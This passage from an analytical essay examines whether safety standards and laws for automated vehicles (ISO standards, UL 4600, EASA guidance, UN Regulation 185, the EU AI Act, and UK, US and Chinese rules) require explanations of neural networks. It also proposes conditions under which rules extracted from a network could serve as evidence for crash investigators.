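Waymo gave causes for the school bus and construction faults and changed its software accordingly, yet similar behaviour returned. Waymo may not have fully understood the faults, as Goodall could argue, or it may have understood them and still failed to repair them. Public documents do not show which, so the recalls do not establish whether better explanations would have prevented the repeated failures.

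### What fleet totals can show

Waymo can reply that its cars are much safer than human drivers despite these faults. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. The result depends on how well the comparison matches the roads and conditions in which the cars drive, but a difference this large is strong evidence that they are safer on average. Requiring explanations could cause many injuries if it kept such cars off the road for years.

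The total is a poor measure of particular faults, because a fault can be dangerous for months before anyone is hurt. The 12 school bus citations and the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 involved no collisions, so they would not add to a count of injury crashes. The autumn incidents also happened after the period Waymo analysed.

A crash count also does not show whether the car made a reasonable choice. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA noted that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The crash counts once in the statistics whether the car was going too fast for the street or reacted better than any human driver could have.

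Totals can also hide the kind of preference that worried Goodall. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 human crashes would have injured only people in vehicles and 200 would have injured pedestrians or cyclists, while the automated fleet's figures are 60 and 120. The total is still 82% lower, but crashes that injure only vehicle occupants fell by 92.5% and those that injure pedestrians or cyclists by only 40%. Publishing the two figures separately would reveal the gap but not the reason for it. The software might give more weight to occupants' lives, detect cyclists too late, or drive in areas where more people walk and cycle.

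## What safety standards and law would require

Investigators can work only with what a manufacturer has recorded, and standards and laws increasingly specify what it must record. For road vehicles, the main standards and laws require manufacturers to argue in advance that a car is safe, record what it does and report what goes wrong. They treat an explanation of what a neural network has learned as optional evidence at most. The European aviation regulator does ask developers for explanations, but its guidance is not yet binding.

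### Standards for road vehicles

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers write safety requirements, assign each one to specific hardware or software, and test whether that hardware or software meets it. These records largely explain why a car braked when ordinary code made the decision, but they explain much less when a neural network did, because nobody can identify the weights that implement "brake for pedestrians".

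A network can also cause a crash without malfunctioning, if it works as designed but produces the wrong output for an unusual scene. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. Developers look for conditions that could trigger these errors, reduce the risk, and collect evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. One condition they should look for is a person crossing away from a crosswalk, which Uber failed to allow for.

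ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. According to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. A manufacturer could include extracted rules in that argument but would not have to.

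The contents list of the August 2024 draft includes methods for explaining a network, under the headings "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". Saliency maps are a kind of heat map. Both headings are in an annex that ISO labels "informative", meaning it contains advice rather than requirements. More detailed requirements may take a while. A proposed second part on general requirements, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), has carried the stage code for abandoned proposals since 16 March 2026, although ISO may continue the work in another form.

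UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car brakes for pedestrians ahead. The argument might have two parts:

1. The perception software detects pedestrians. The evidence is a set of test results.
2. The planner brakes whenever the perception software reports a pedestrian within 20 metres. The evidence is an extracted rule and a solver's proof that the planning network obeys it.

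The proof makes the second part very strong but does not support the first. If the perception software misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the car will still fail to brake for that pedestrian. UL 4600 largely lets the developer choose the technology and evidence, so it does not require rule extraction or any other explanation method. It does require an independent assessment of the safety case.

### Aviation guidance with explanation objectives

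EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper sets out nine objectives for explaining a system to people other than its users:

- **EXP-01 to EXP-03:** The developer identifies who needs explanations and what each group needs, then documents the methods that will meet those needs.
- **EXP-04 to EXP-08:** The system indicates how confident it is in its output. It monitors whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and the developer ensures that the results are recorded.
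- **EXP-09:** The developer provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

EASA's intended audience for explanations includes engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. EASA distinguishes an explanation of the learned component itself, which Goodall's inspector needs, from an explanation of one output, which the engineer repairing a fault needs. Its stated goals include detecting bias that remains after training and showing that the system has no unintended behaviour, which is close to Goodall's worry about hidden preferences.

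EXP-03 is weaker than it looks, because the developer both defines the need for explanation and chooses the method. EASA's examples of methods, offered only as illustrations, come from work on image networks. They are pictures of what a network's filters respond to, heat maps, and approximations of the network around a single input. An extracted rule set could count as an explanation of the whole component, but a developer who defined the need narrowly might satisfy EXP-03 with heat maps. EASA calls explainability a key area of current research and expects better methods to emerge.

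Under the recording objective, accident investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. They should also receive tools to convert the data into a form that people can analyse. On an aircraft, the data must be stored in memory that can survive a crash. Similar recordings from a car would give an engineer the inputs needed to rerun its neural network after a crash.

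EASA also has two objectives for surrogates, its term for learned models that replace slower simulations, usually of physics. The developer must document how accurate the original simulation is and identify the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces, because the surrogate is "another step away from reality". The same concern applies to rules that imitate a neural network, although EASA did not write these objectives for them. A safety case that relied on such rules would need evidence about the network and separate evidence that the rules match it.

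In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested that an AI tool used in safety work may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but should be qualified if people rely on the output unchecked. For rule extraction, this approach would favour methods whose rules a solver can prove. Errors in the extraction program would then not endanger anyone, because the solver would reject false rules. Trust in a rule set supported only by a fidelity score would depend much more on the program that produced it.

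Issue 02 covers only systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. A driverless car would be closer to EASA's Level 3, "advanced automation", which EASA first covered in a proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026. The proposal also extends to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic (EASA, 2026). Comments on it closed on 12 August.

Binding rules may follow, as EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the subjects covered and reports that a second proposal will link the specifications to existing aviation rules. None of this will apply to cars, but road regulators could adapt it.

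### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations have two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

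Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, it will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months.

The drafts contain few fixed tests. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that they set no single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

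According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, vehicles must also be able to record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences. Published summaries of the regulations do not list a requirement to explain learned decisions. After a crash, an investigator could therefore have a complete record of the car's actions without knowing why its network produced them.

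That is unlikely to change soon. A draft guidance document from May 2026 explains the rules but introduces no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a request to authorise the working group to draft amendments in at least two rounds, with final drafts due by January 2029. The amendments could include a duty to explain, but nobody appears to have promised one.

The same UN forum had discussed AI separately. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) describes a document that recommends validating AI systems before deployment and renewing certification if an update significantly changes a certified function. Its drafters first intended it as a resolution but changed it to guidance because the text was not mature enough.

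The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, makes the clearest call for explanations in road transport, though its recommendations do not bind any country. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends designing AI systems to explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions, to keep known risks from recurring. This is also Goodall's first argument for rule extraction. The ITF also wants authorities to make companies report safety-relevant incidents, and suggests that data on near misses may be useful too.

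### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats many safety components of regulated products as high-risk, and these can include the learned software that drives a car. However, Article 2(2) exempts vehicles and aircraft from most of the duties that normally apply to high-risk systems. Only the classification rule, the articles that amend other EU laws and a review clause apply to them directly.

The other duties can reach vehicles through type-approval law. Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act amend the two main EU regulations on vehicle approval and vehicle safety. When the European Commission writes detailed rules under those regulations for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The Commission has considerable freedom because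 it only has to take these requirements "into account", so a transparency duty for cars would depend on what it writes into the vehicle rules. Article 108 does the same for aviation, where EASA's 2025 proposal shows what the result might look like.

Article 13 sets the transparency duty for high-risk systems elsewhere, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must design the system so that the organisation using it (the deployer) can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. Article 13 does not require a reason for every output, and it does not mention crash investigators.

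Copying Article 13 into vehicle law would therefore do little to help Goodall's inspector. A robotaxi company that develops its own software and runs its own fleet is both provider and deployer, so the article would only require it to explain the system to itself. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but it covers listed uses such as hiring and credit, not decisions made by a car's software in a crash.

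The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *The National Law Review* reported that month that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay has little direct effect on cars because most of these duties never applied to them directly.

### Britain, the United States and China

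Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to prevent future harm, not to assign blame, and makes it an offence in some circumstances to withhold safety information from the authorities. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Act does not require a company to explain what its network has learned, but inspectors could ask for any explanations it has.

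In the United States, NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The US representative said in January 2026 that the country would publish the draft global regulation for public comment. In October, NHTSA gave the UN working group a list of possible chapters for further work, on subjects such as the safety case, work zones, and the capture and reporting of data (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). No listed chapter is about explanation, though several could include it.

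China has gone further towards fixed requirements. Its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, appeared on 30 July 2026 and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the driver fails to take over when asked, for example, the car must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or stop in its lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe. It must also switch on its hazard lights. These rules prescribe the car's behaviour in detail, but following them would not explain the network that caused the problem. A separate Chinese standard, GB 44497-2024, covers data recording.

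### Traffic law in machine-readable form

Some companies propose checking a car's behaviour against written law instead of extracting rules from its network. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026) describes a system from Ignite, a software venture of the car parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, which Samsung owns. The partners turn traffic law into machine-readable rules, and a program continuously checks whether the car obeys them. They claim this gives regulators deterministic evidence of why a car made each decision.

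That is a vendor's claim, and it treats obeying a rule as the same as acting because of it. Suppose a car stops at a red light only because the vehicle in front has stopped. The check would find no violation, but a report that the car "stopped because the light was red" would be false. At the next red light with no vehicle in front, the car may drive through. The check would record that violation but could not have predicted it from the earlier stop. The check also depends on the car's perception, so it would miss a violation if the car mistook a red light for a green one.

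The approach is still attractive because a legal rule has a clear meaning, it does not change when the manufacturer retrains the network, and an inspector can apply it without seeing the network's weights. Such rules resemble the written limits in Goodall's first phase, and the International Transport Forum also recommends machine-readable traffic rules. EASA has noticed that some aviation companies are moving back towards AI based on explicit knowledge because of strict safety standards. But traffic law rarely specifies how to divide risk between an occupant and a cyclist, so a car could pass every check and still have the kind of preference Goodall wanted to expose.

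### A readiness list for extracted rules

These standards and laws do not set conditions specifically for extracted rules. The conditions listed below come from what the standards and laws require of other safety evidence and from what an investigator would need. The numerical limits are suggestions.

| Condition | Test | Demanded or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the terms | Two groups apply each condition to the same recordings. They agree with each other and with the program in at least 95% of cases. | EASA guidance asks for understandable explanations for users; the test is inferred |
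| Rules match the network in crashes and near misses | No disagreement in 3,000 varied cases | Inferred |
| The rules' reliability is known for a stated region | A solver's proof for stated input ranges, or an upper limit on the error rate for a stated type of situation | Inferred; EASA guidance asks for monitoring of input limits |
| There is a stated answer where no rule applies | The program marks every such case, and the manufacturer reports their share among crashes and near misses | Inferred |
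| The rules run fast enough | The longest running time on the car's own computer is shorter than the time between decisions | Inferred; needed only if the rules run in the car |
| The rules match the current software | The manufacturer extracts the rules again and repeats the tests before releasing an update | Inferred; UN rules and EASA guidance ask for other checks after changes |
| Investigators can use the rules | Investigators find planted faults significantly more often with the rules than without them | Inferred; EASA guidance names investigators as an audience |
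| An independent body has audited the rules | The auditor repeats the extraction and tests the rules on cases the manufacturer has not seen | UL 4600 demands independent assessment of the safety case; the test is inferred |

Not every use of rules needs all eight. An engineer investigating a crash can use a rule as a lead and test it on the recorded case, so the rule doesn't need high fidelity everywhere. A manufacturer that cites the rules in a safety case needs much stronger evidence, because nobody will check each decision afterwards. If the rules control the car directly, they no longer need to match a network, but they must run quickly. At ten decisions a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers two metres in the time available for each decision.

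A proof for stated input ranges still holds when conditions change, as long as every input stays within its range, which a monitor can easily check. A tested error rate also depends on how common each situation is. Suppose the rules always match the network on dry roads but fail to match it in 10% of cases on wet ones. If 1% of the test cases were wet, the measured error rate is 0.1%. In a month when 30% of cases are wet, the error rate rises to 3%, even though every input may still be within its range. In its guidance, EASA therefore asks developers to monitor the distribution of inputs as well as their limits.

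Reports under the new UN rules could supply some of the crash and near-miss cases, but a brief account of an incident is not enough, because the tester needs the full inputs in a form the network can process to measure fidelity. Manufacturers could fill gaps with simulated cases if they are realistic enough.

Under the UN approach, retraining creates a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before sending it to cars. Another document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs links this process to UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. Under EASA's guidance, developers should revisit their explanation methods for three of four listed types of change, and the monitoring and recording objectives for all four. Neither text mentions extracting rules again after a change, but rules extracted before retraining are poor evidence about the retrained system.

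The old rules can still be useful for comparison. Suppose they matched the previous network on all 3,000 test cases but match the new one on only 2,940. The other 60 are cases where the update changed the network's behaviour, and engineers can check before release whether each change is an intended improvement or a side effect.

The test with investigators needs more participants than most explanation studies use. If investigators find half of the planted faults without the rules and 70% with them, a study needs about 93 independent diagnoses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Some cases should include a rule that sounds sensible but describes a faulty decision, because people in the insulin study followed wrong advice when it came with an explanation. The researchers should score the investigators' diagnoses rather than their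 satisfaction.

To measure fidelity, an auditor needs to query the network as well as read the rules, but manufacturers may resist this for commercial reasons. The auditor should also keep some test cases secret. The International Transport Forum warns that manufacturers can tune their cars to known test scenarios, and they could tune a rule set in the same way. Secure access on the manufacturer's premises would protect the network's weights while letting the auditor run new cases.
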